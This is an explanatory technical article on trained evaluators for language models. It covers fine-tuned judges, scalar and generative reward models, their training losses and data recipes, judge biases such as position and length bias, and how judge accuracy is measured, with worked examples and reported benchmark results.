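# Trained evaluators: fine-tuned judges and generative reward models

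## Judging by prompt, and why evaluators are trained

An evaluator is a model that judges the answers of other language models. Developers use evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as an explanation, a letter or a travel plan, has no answer key. The easiest way to get an evaluator is to describe the job to a general language model in a prompt, which makes it a prompted judge. Developers can also make a trained evaluator by adjusting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using examples of judgments or rewards for judging correctly. The three main kinds of trained evaluator are the fine-tuned judge, the scalar reward model and the generative reward model.

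### One question, four evaluators

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) uses a simple arithmetic problem to show how a judge can go wrong. Benjamin buys five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each, so he pays $280. Suppose Answer A gives only "$280", while Answer B neatly sets out the correct subtotals ($100, $90 and $90) but adds them up to $295.

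A prompted judge receives one long text containing an instruction, the question and the two labelled answers. In their default instruction, Zheng and colleagues ask the model to act as an impartial judge, list criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and warn it not to be swayed by the answers' order or length. The judge writes a short explanation and then a letter (A, B, or C for a tie), which a script extracts. Here the output should be something like "A has the correct total, B adds wrongly" and the letter A. In the example Zheng and colleagues published, both answers were wrong, at $115 and $295. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, put the total at $295 and judged the second answer correct. When the researchers gave it only the question, it got the correct total, $280.

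A fine-tuned judge looks much like a prompted one from the outside, but it has learned the task and the output format through training. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a judge that takes an instruction and two responses and returns "1", "2" or "Tie", along with a reason and a reference response of its own. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trains a judge that takes a single answer, a reference answer and a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means, then writes feedback followed by a score. With the rubric "is the total correct?" and the reference "$280", Answer A should get a 5 and Answer B a score near 1.

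A scalar reward model takes a question and one answer and outputs a single number instead of text. It is a language model with a linear layer on top that converts the model's internal state into a score. Comparing Answer A with Answer B takes two runs, which might give scores of 1.5 and 0.3.

A generative reward model, unlike a scalar one, produces text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained one that takes a question with one or more answers, writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. For the sum, the principles might be a correct total and clear working, and the scores 8 and 3. A scalar model gives the same score on every run, but this one can write a different critique each time, so its users can sample several and add up the scores. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026),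 in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe generative reward models that write no critique and whose reward is the probability they assign to a token (a word or piece of a word) such as "yes".

Fine-tuned judges and generative reward models differ little, since both give their verdicts in generated tokens, and the name often reflects the intended use more than the mechanism. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its model a judge and puts it in the same category as the generative reward model of Liu and colleagues.

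### One answer or two, measuring or rewarding

Pointwise judging scores one answer alone, and pairwise judging picks the better of two. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to both. In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models: 6 models make 15 pairs, and 60 make 1,770. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but it may miss subtle differences between two good answers, and its scores change more than pairwise results when the judge is replaced with another model.

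The order of answers also can't affect a pointwise judge that sees only one answer at a time, which is why Whitehouse and colleagues call pointwise judges inherently consistent. Liu and colleagues use "pointwise" more broadly, for any model that gives each answer its own score, even when several answers share a prompt. They shuffle the answers before each sample to avoid position effects.

A verdict is mainly used either to measure a model, for example to check whether this month's version beats last month's, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model in training (the policy) produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the two uses pose nearly the same problem, but that the research communities working on them rarely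 cite each other. In Gehrmann's counts, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. An evaluator that overrates tidy but wrong sums will distort a ranking when used as a metric, but when used as a reward model it will also train the policy to produce such sums.

### How a scalar reward model learns its numbers

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 1.5, and much easier to say which of two answers is better. Scalar reward models therefore usually learn from pairs, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the better answer wins:

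P(better wins) = σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward that the model gives, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

averaged over all the labelled pairs. Suppose that early in training the model gives the curt $280 a reward of 0.4 and the tidy $295 a reward of 1.2. The gap is −0.8, σ of the gap is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Later the rewards are 1.5 and 0.3, so the gap is 1.2, σ is 0.77 and the loss has dropped to 0.26. The pull on the gap has size 1 − σ, which is 0.69 in the early case and 0.23 in the later one, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly move it most.

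The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself, and the loss doesn't make a 1.5 on an arithmetic problem comparable with a 1.5 on a cover letter. The loss also doesn't depend on why an answer was preferred, so if the labellers tended to prefer longer answers, the model can reduce the loss by rewarding length.

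### Three biases

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two lists of Japanese business etiquette, then compared them again with the order reversed. Both times, its explanation described the first list as more detailed. Both explanations were fluent, so reading only one would not have revealed the bias.

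Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items, and put the new versions in front of the originals. A judge fails if it prefers the padded answer. GPT-3.5 failed on 91.3% of the answers and GPT-4 on 8.7%.

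Self-preference, or self-enhancement bias, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is the hardest of the three biases to establish, because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores, so testing for it requires an outside standard such as human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the models had a self-preference bias.

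Position bias is also the easiest to correct, as *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out, because one can reorder the options. Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Length and authorship can't be swapped as cleanly, because changing either usually changes the answer's quality too.

These biases persisted after the models of 2023. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three in judges that handle images as well as text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction tuned on one provider's model may not work on another's.

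### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer labeled as better. Consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks that answer in both orders of presentation. The gap between the two can be large, as ten invented pairs show. The judge in this example decides some pairs on merit and picks whichever answer comes first when it is unsure.

| Pairs | Better answer stands (original order) | Judge picks, original order | Judge picks, swapped order | Right in both orders |
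|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | first | first (right) | second (right) | yes |
| 3–4 | second | second (right) | first (right) | yes |
| 5–7 | first | first (right) | first (wrong) | no |
| 8–9 | second | first (wrong) | first (right) | no |
| 10 | second | first (wrong) | second (wrong) | no |

In the original order, the judge is right on seven of the ten pairs, so a paper using only this order would report 70% accuracy. Accuracy in the swapped order is 60%. Consistent accuracy is 40%, because the judge is right in both orders only on pairs 1 to 4. Consistency is 50%, because it counts every pair where the judge picks the same answer in both orders, right or wrong, and so includes pair 10, which the judge gets wrong both times. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls this measure position consistency, and also lists preference fairness, which measures how far the judge favors one position.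 Here, the judge picks the answer shown first in all five inconsistent pairs.

The same judge looks more accurate if we exclude the five pairs on which it contradicted itself. It is then right on four of the remaining five, or 80%. A much-cited result from Zheng and colleagues involves a similar exclusion. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on first-turn questions, but that figure leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. With those included as ties, agreement was 66%. Humans agreed with one another 81% and 63% of the time on the same two measures, so GPT-4 compares well with people on both. Still, the 85% figure alone is a poor guide to how often a single GPT-4 verdict matched a single person's.

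Raw percentages have another weakness, which is that luck contributes to them. Guessing gets 50% with two options and 33% when ties count as a third, but only about 25% on consistent accuracy, where two independent guesses must both come out right. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0% there. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes the luck out:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

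Chance agreement is how often the judge and the labels would agree if each chose first and second at the same overall rates as before, but regardless of content. In the original order of the ten pairs, the labels split evenly between first and second, while the judge picks first eight times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. Kappa matters most on lopsided data. If the better answer comes first in 90 of 100 pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of zero.

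### The case for training

Automatic scores served as training rewards well before chatbots. Gehrmann traces the practice to translation and summarisation systems of the 2010s, whose developers rewarded word overlap with a human reference and got text that contained the right words but was garbled. Learned reward models followed, first for games and robotics in 2017 and then for summaries in 2020. The prompted judge became a standard tool in 2023, and researchers began trying to replace it almost at once. Zheng and colleagues themselves tried a fine-tuned judge in an appendix, and *PandaLM* and *Prometheus* appeared the same year. Some of the reasons that these and later papers give for training an evaluator are weaker than they look.

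Cost is the most concrete reason to train an evaluator. Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000, whereas a team running its own small judge pays only for computing time. A fair comparison has to include the cost of training data and hosting, and the evaluators must be equally accurate. It should also count tokens, since writing a long critique before each score reduces the saving.

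Wang and colleagues stress that a judge run on local machines protects privacy because it sends no data to an outside company. Kim and colleagues add that a provider can change a proprietary model at any time, making earlier evaluations impossible to repeat, while stored weights stay the same. Both points are sound, but a prompted judge built on an open model has the same advantages, so they favour training only if open models judge badly without it. This was the case in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tried the open model Vicuna-13B as a prompted judge and a script could not parse its output in at least 22.5% of cases. By 2025 it seemed less true. In a table that Whitehouse and colleagues compiled, the open model Llama-3.3-70B, with no training as a judge, scored 65.8% on a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4o.

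*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) claims that fine-tuned judges "alleviate the biases and shortcomings of prompted judges", but also warns that they can overfit their training data. One reason to doubt the claim is that PandaLM and Prometheus learned from the judgments of prompted models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respectively, and may have inherited their biases. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's verdict sometimes changed when the two answers were swapped, and they discarded those examples from PandaLM's training data, but this filter does not address any bias towards longer answers. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that its fine-tuned judge still favoured the first answer. The judge also did poorly with a reference answer in the prompt if it had trained without one, and without a reference answer if it had trained with one. Testing whether a fine-tuned judge is less biased than the prompted judge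 it replaces requires comparing them on the same pairs, in both orders.

There is fairly good early evidence that training can fit an evaluator to one task. Gehrmann compared prompted models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an older model trained on human ratings of whether a summary is faithful to its source article. The older model did better, although he allows that quirks in the ratings might explain part of the gap. But a closely fitted evaluator is less flexible. Kim's group acknowledges that its successor model, *Prometheus 2* (2024), can only score answers from 1 to 5 or choose between two, while a proprietary model can follow almost any format that a prompt describes well. A trained evaluator's results on the format it was trained for are therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

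## Supervised fine-tuning of a judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on examples of the output it should produce. For a judge, each example contains a question, one or two answers, and the judgment the model should write. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu et al., 2024) divides the work into collecting data, designing the prompt and training. Training is fairly standard, so most of the decisions concern the data, above all the source of the judgments.

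### Questions, answers and the first designs

Developers usually take the questions for training a judge from existing datasets. PandaLM uses the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, an early open dataset for training chatbots. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, started from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to classify the requests by topic and kept 20,582 labelled as reasoning, because they expected those to be hard.

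Developers next sample answers, usually from several models, because a judge trained on one model's answers may learn that model's habits. PandaLM's training data includes answers from five models and JudgeLM's from eleven. The data for FARE, the judges trained in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), includes answers from twelve models in six families. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses several models, but takes both answers in a pair from the same one. Otherwise a judge could learn that answers in one model's style tend to be right, and ignore the reasoning.

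Huang and colleagues compared four judges from 2023, all with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The judges' base models are out of date, but developers training newer judges still choose among the same kinds of labels and formats.

| Judge | Base model | Source of the labels | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | Picks the better of two answers |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | GPT-4 | Grades both answers in a pair |
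| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 Chat | Human preferences | Picks the better of two, or grades one |
| Prometheus | LLaMA 2 Chat | GPT-4 | Grades one answer |

Auto-J's entry covers only its verdicts because Singh and colleagues cite it as an example of a judge whose explanations come from a teacher model. Humans labelled the test sets for PandaLM and Auto-J, while GPT-4 labelled those for JudgeLM and Prometheus, so a high score on the JudgeLM or Prometheus test set measures agreement with the teacher.

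### Where the verdicts come from

Human preferences are the most direct source of verdicts. Some datasets record which answer a person chose, while others must be converted into verdicts. In HelpSteer2, people score each answer for five qualities, and Wang and colleagues derived a verdict from the weighted sum of the scores, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The negative weight means that the labels penalize wordiness. Human labels are expensive, especially for code and mathematics, and they become outdated as the models whose answers they describe fall out of use.

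A teacher's verdicts are cheap and available for any question, at the risk of passing on the teacher's biases.

Where questions have an answer key, developers need neither people nor teacher models. Xu and colleagues' version, generate-then-grade, samples up to 20 answers to a question, checks each against the key, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. For the bookshop sum, any answer ending in $280 is correct. The method can only use questions that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. When Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the share of usable questions ran from 36% for Gemma-2-9B to 65% for Mistral-Small-24B. Questions dropped out when they were too hard for weak models or too easy for strong ones, so the resulting pairs are mostly of medium difficulty. The check covers only the final answer,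 so a solution that reaches $280 through two errors that cancel out still counts as the better one.

The remaining option is to make one of the answers worse on purpose. For code that calls external tools, Xu and colleagues wrote programs that insert errors into correct calls, such as an extra argument or a value of the wrong type. This may have helped their judge, FARE-20B, a good deal. It scored 76.7% on a tool-use benchmark, compared with 61.3% for its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, but gained only 0.6 points on RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models.

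*Self-Taught Evaluators* describes a method for ordinary text. A model answers the original question, then writes a slightly different question and answers that one well. The second answer serves as the worse answer to the original question. In the bookshop sum, the altered question might price the history books at $35 instead of $30. A good answer to it adds $100, $105 and $90 to get $295, which is wrong for the original question. This method scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs, compared with 80.7% for asking the model outright for a bad answer, probably because deliberately bad answers are too easy to spot. Nobody checks that the second answer is worse, though, so some of the labels must be wrong.

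Wang and colleagues also compared these synthetic pairs with the human labels of HelpSteer2 by training Llama-3-70B-Instruct on each. Before training, the model scored 75.4% on RewardBench. After one round, it scored 85.6% with the human labels and 83.9% with the synthetic pairs. After four rounds, the synthetic pairs led by 87.7% to 87.0%, and a fifth round raised their score to 88.3%. The paper's introduction compares this 88.3% with the 85.6% from one round on human labels, but the difference was only 0.7 points when both had four rounds. The best synthetic result was slightly below the 88.8% scored by a scalar reward model trained on the same human labels.

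The judge improved much less on tests labeled by people. Its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and its accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose by 5.5 points. The 13-point gain on RewardBench therefore overstates how much closer the judge came to human opinion.

### Getting the rationales

A human preference or an answer key provides a verdict but no explanation. To get explanations, developers use rejection sampling, in which a model writes several judgments of a pair and the developers keep one whose verdict matches the label. In "Self-Taught Evaluators", Wang and colleagues sampled 15 judgments per pair, kept a correct one at random, and dropped the pair if none were correct. They fine-tuned the model on the judgments they kept, used it to judge all the pairs again, and repeated the cycle, starting each fine-tuning run from the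 original Llama weights. A better judge gets more pairs right, so the training set can grow from round to round. The judge was not entirely self-taught, because another model, Mixtral, wrote the judgments for the first round.

Xu and colleagues train a judge without a teacher because a teacher's text differs from what the judge would write. A judge trained on that text learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. They instead sample four judgments per input from the judge being trained, keep one correct judgment, update the weights, and move on to a fresh batch without restarting training. This method was simple enough to run on 2.5 million samples.

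The weak point of rejection sampling is that a judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck. A judge that guesses will produce at least one correct verdict in four attempts 94% of the time, and almost always in 15 attempts. The filter then keeps the correct verdict along with its worthless rationale.

A stricter filter requires the right verdict in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would produce only one time in four. To build a judge of stories, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each pair of stories twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept the pair only if both verdicts matched a professional screenwriter's choice.

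Order swapping can also enlarge the training set. Each pair appears twice, once in each order, with the correct letter changed to match. The rationale needs changing too, because a sentence about "Answer A" now refers to the other answer, so it is safer to sample a new rationale. Suppose a judge ignores the content and gives the first answer a probability p of being better. Its loss on the verdicts for the two copies is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, so favouring either position raises its loss.

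Removing the incentive may not remove the bias. Wang and colleagues used a milder version, putting the better answer first or second at random and balancing the two labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer2 averaged over both orders rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, while consistent accuracy, which requires the judge to be right in both orders, rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. A judge that contradicts itself on a pair is right in exactly one order, so the share of contradictions is twice the gap between these figures. That share rose from 18% before training to about 21% after.

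### The loss, and which comes first

Whatever their source, the judgments go into the ordinary loss for training language models. Write x for the prompt, including the question and answers, and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the judgment. Training lowers

−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

which is small when the model gives each token of the stored judgment a high probability. Wang and colleagues apply the loss only to the judgment, so the model isn't also learning to write the questions and answers in the prompt.

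With c for the rationale and v for the verdict, the total before dividing by T splits in one of two ways:

rationale first: −log p(c | x) − log p(v | x, c)

verdict first: −log p(v | x) − log p(c | x, v)

If the verdict comes first, the model has to choose a letter before it has written anything. The rationale that follows can justify the choice but can't change it, though a user who needs only the letter can stop generation there to save compute. If the rationale comes first, the judge can work out the bookshop sum before choosing. But errors in the rationale can also carry over to the verdict. GPT-4, for example, wrote down a total of $295 and then approved the answer with that total.

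In both cases the verdict is a tiny part of the loss. Suppose a rationale has 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 each, and the model gives the correct verdict letter a probability of 0.6. The rationale contributes 75 to the total loss and the letter contributes 0.51, less than 1%. The model is therefore trained mostly to imitate the rationale's wording. To counter this, Xu and colleagues remove the rationale from a fixed share of their examples and change the prompt for those examples to ask for the verdict alone.

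Some evidence suggests that the early judges gained little from writing rationales. Huang and colleagues trained one Vicuna model to write judgments and another as a classifier, and also trained DeBERTa, a small older model that writes no text. On JudgeLM's test set, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Auto-J's test set, DeBERTa scored only 31.7%, against 47.6% for the Vicuna that wrote judgments, but the Vicuna classifier stayed within a point of the latter. When the researchers told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old format. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5 from 64.4% to 70.0% on PandaLM's test set. These judges could therefore no longer be prompted to reason first, but testing whether the order matters would require training the same model on the same rationales, placed before the verdict in one version and after it in the other.

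### Learning from wrong judgments

Rejection sampling throws the incorrect judgments away. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, makes use of them. Each example has one prompt x and two judgments of it, y⁺ with the correct verdict and y⁻ with the incorrect one. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets how strongly a change in probability counts. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that it compares two judgments instead of two answers and replaces the separate reward with β times the change in a judgment's log-probability since training began.

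Before training, neither log-probability has changed, so the gap is zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 4 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 6. With β at 0.1, the value inside σ is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so σ is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the correct judgment had fallen by 2 and that of the incorrect one by 12. DPO can therefore make correct judgments less likely, as long as the log-probability of incorrect ones falls by more. Several recipes counteract this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on y⁺.

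### From 1,000 pairs to training sets

An example with invented rates shows how much data the filters remove. Suppose a teacher writes four judgments for each of 1,000 pairs with reliable labels, and on 160 of those pairs it picks at random between the two responses. On the other 840, all four judgments are correct for 540 pairs, some but not all are correct for 160, and none are correct for 140. On the 160 random pairs, all four are correct for 10, some but not all for 140, and none for 10. In total, 550 pairs have only correct judgments, 300 have both kinds, and 150 have only incorrect ones.

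Rejection sampling keeps the 550 pairs and the 300 mixed pairs. For the stricter filter, the teacher judges each of these 850 pairs again with the answers swapped. If it is right on 90% of the 700 pairs where it isn't guessing and on half of the 150 where it is, 630 + 75 = 705 pairs remain, each with a correct judgment in both orders. DPO needs a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same pair, so it can use only the 300 mixed pairs.

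| Training set | Pairs left | Training examples | Pairs on which the teacher guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one order | 850 | 850 | 150 (18%) |
| Fine-tuning, both orders | 705 | 1,410 | 75 (11%) |
| DPO | 300 | 300 | 140 (47%) |

Swapping removes half of the lucky rationales, but the set still grows because each surviving pair appears twice. The DPO set is the smallest, and nearly half of it comes from pairs that the teacher couldn't judge reliably. The verdict labels for those pairs are still correct, but the difference between the two rationales may be noise.

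The filter can remove a much larger share of real data. *Rewarding Creativity* kept about 1,400 of its over 4,000 labelled pairs after the two-order filter, roughly 35%, compared with 70% in this example. Taste in stories is presumably harder for a teacher to match than correctness. The researchers saved the rejected pairs for a later stage of reinforcement learning, which needs the label but no rationale.

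### A recipe from 2025

Singh and colleagues trained judges to study how well such models hold up over time. They describe their training method in unusual detail and compare three ways of training on the same data. Their questions come from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of several open models, checked them against the answer key, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. No judge trained on answers from its own base model.

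GPT-4o, the teacher, judged every pair several times, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which it produced at least one correct and one incorrect judgment. The resulting training sets had 70,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. The researchers fine-tuned on the correct judgments, ran DPO on correct and incorrect ones with β = 0.1, and also trained with both losses weighted equally. They trained the mathematics judges for three epochs and the MMLU-Pro judges for ten.

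The test used 2,500 new pairs per dataset, each in both orders. The figures below give the judges' consistent accuracy on mathematics questions absent from the training data. These judges were trained and tested on answers from the newer, stronger group of models. Guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | No training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 42.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
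| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 43.9% | 59.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 47.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |

Without training, the two small models were barely better than chance. Fine-tuning on correct judgments alone added 10 to 15 points. Using DPO to train on incorrect judgments as well added far more, and the combined loss did best for all three models. The methods ranked the same on MMLU-Pro, where Mistral-24B scored 36.3% without training, 44.0% with fine-tuning, 55.8% with DPO and 57.3% with the combined loss. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, since DPO alone did slightly worse than fine-tuning, but the two together beat either by at least 17 points.

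The comparison slightly disadvantages plain fine-tuning. The researchers kept only pairs on which GPT-4o was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which gave each method the same inputs but discarded the pairs on which GPT-4o was always right. Fine-tuning could have used those. This choice may explain some of DPO's lead, though the 22-point gap for Mistral-24B is too wide to attribute to it with any confidence.

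### Critiques written by people

All these recipes check the verdict but not the rationale. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to supervise the rationale as well, with human-written critiques. Such critiques are scarce, and only 12,000 of their 60,000 preference pairs have one. The rest have only a verdict.

Fine-tuning directly on the critiques gave mixed results. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1% to 65.2%, but Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. *EnGRICH* instead uses the critiques to learn what a good rationale should mention. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a list of key points. One helper model learns to produce such a list from the question and answers alone, so that it also works on pairs without a critique. A second helper compares the judge's rationale with the list and marks each point as matched, missing or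 incorrect. With m, u and e for the three counts, the rationale's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A rationale that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The judge then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict and a bonus proportional to this score. An incorrect verdict gets no bonus, however good the rationale. After training, the judge works without the helpers.

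The average rose to 69.2% for Qwen3-4B and 70.3% for Gemma3-12B, from 65.9% and 67.4% with a reward for the verdict alone. The rationales also seem to have improved, although the grader was GPT-5.5, itself a prompted judge. Among Gemma's correct verdicts, 17% were based on an unreliable critique, compared with 26% in a version without the bonus.

The human critiques alone did not produce this gain. In the full method, the helper that lists key points keeps training alongside the judge on all 60,000 pairs. When the researchers froze the helper after it had learned from the critiques, Gemma's average over the seven benchmarks was 66.7%, slightly below the 67.4% it reached without critiques.

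## Generative verifiers that turn token probabilities into rewards

When a fine-tuned judge writes "A", the letter doesn't show how close the decision was, but the model's token probabilities do. Before writing each token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit z, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z_token) / Σ exp(z)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A generative reward model can use one of these probabilities as its reward. The method goes back to two papers from 2024. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, August 2024) trained models to predict whether a single solution is correct, and *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, October 2024) trained one to predict which of two answers is better. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters and are now old, so the comparisons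 within each paper matter more than the absolute scores.

### Three ways to get a number

For a single answer, the prompt ends with a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the reward is p(Yes). For the tidy but wrong $295 answer to the bookshop sum, suppose "Yes" gets a logit of 1.2, "No" gets a logit of 2.0, and the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 0.6. Then p(Yes) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39 + 0.6) = 0.29.

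Leaving out the other tokens gives 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39) = 0.31, which equals σ(1.2 − 2.0). The generative model is therefore very close to a scalar one here. Each logit is the dot product of the model's internal state and that token's stored vector, so the gap between the two logits is a linear function of the internal state, like a scalar model's reward. The main difference is that the vectors for "Yes" and "No" already reflect how people use those words.

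For a pair of answers, the reward for answer A is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the correct $280 answer is shown first and the model assigns probabilities of 0.54 to "A" and 0.36 to "B", the $280 answer gets 0.60. If swapping the order changes these to 0.50 and 0.40, the $280 answer, now B, gets 0.44. A written verdict would have switched to the wrong answer, but the average reward over both orders, 0.52, still slightly favours the right one. Some versions skip the normalization. For example, *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the reward as the log-probability of the token "A".

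For a rating scale, the reward is the expected score, Σ s·p(s). Here are two invented cover letters on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.85 |
| Letter Y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |

A judge that outputs its most likely score would give both letters a 3. The expected score separates them, but it is the same 3.0 for a model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 as for one that puts it all on 3. According to *Z-Reward* (2026), some developers in image-quality assessment therefore train on the whole distribution of ratings instead of one correct level, which preserves more of the uncertainty.

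### Checking one solution

Zhang and colleagues use the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a single word. With I for the Yes/No question, y⁺ for a correct solution and y⁻ for an incorrect one, training lowers

−log p(Yes | x, y⁺, I) − log p(No | x, y⁻, I)

on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. For the $295 answer above, p(No) is 0.65, so the loss is 0.43. The researchers also train the same model to write correct solutions, adding that loss with a weight λ of 1/4 for school mathematics and 1/3 for their algorithmic tasks. This joint training improved verification on every task, although too much solution writing made it worse.

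In the reasoning variant, the model generates a rationale first, and the reward is p(Yes) given that rationale. For the algorithmic tasks, a program generated error-free training rationales. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro generated them with access to a correct solution, which made errors easier to spot. The researchers kept the rationales that reached the right verdict and removed the correct solution from the training prompt. At test time, they averaged p(Yes) over 32 rationales per solution.

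The main test of the verifiers was best-of-N, in which a generator writes N solutions, the verifier scores them, and the top-scoring one counts as the answer. For two algorithmic tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, the verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. Best-of-N with the reasoning verifier raised the share of these problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve. On GSM8K, the share rose from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on GSM8K also raised results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%.

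Gains like these overstate the advantage over a scalar verifier, as the GSM8K-trained verifiers' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, make clear:

| MMLU subject | One attempt, no verifier | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
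| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 37.9% to 53.5% on abstract algebra, but the scalar verifier alone achieves 12 of those 16 points. Still, the reasoning verifier's lead grows as the subject gets further from school mathematics. On MATH, it matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with about five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. Checking those five solutions takes 160 written rationales, at 32 each, while the scalar verifier needs only 32 runs that produce no text.

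Without reasoning, the generative verifier matched the scalar one or did slightly better. This is unsurprising, because the scalar baseline was also a language model, and its score came from the logit of one special token. The slight lead might come from the joint training, which the scalar verifier did not get.

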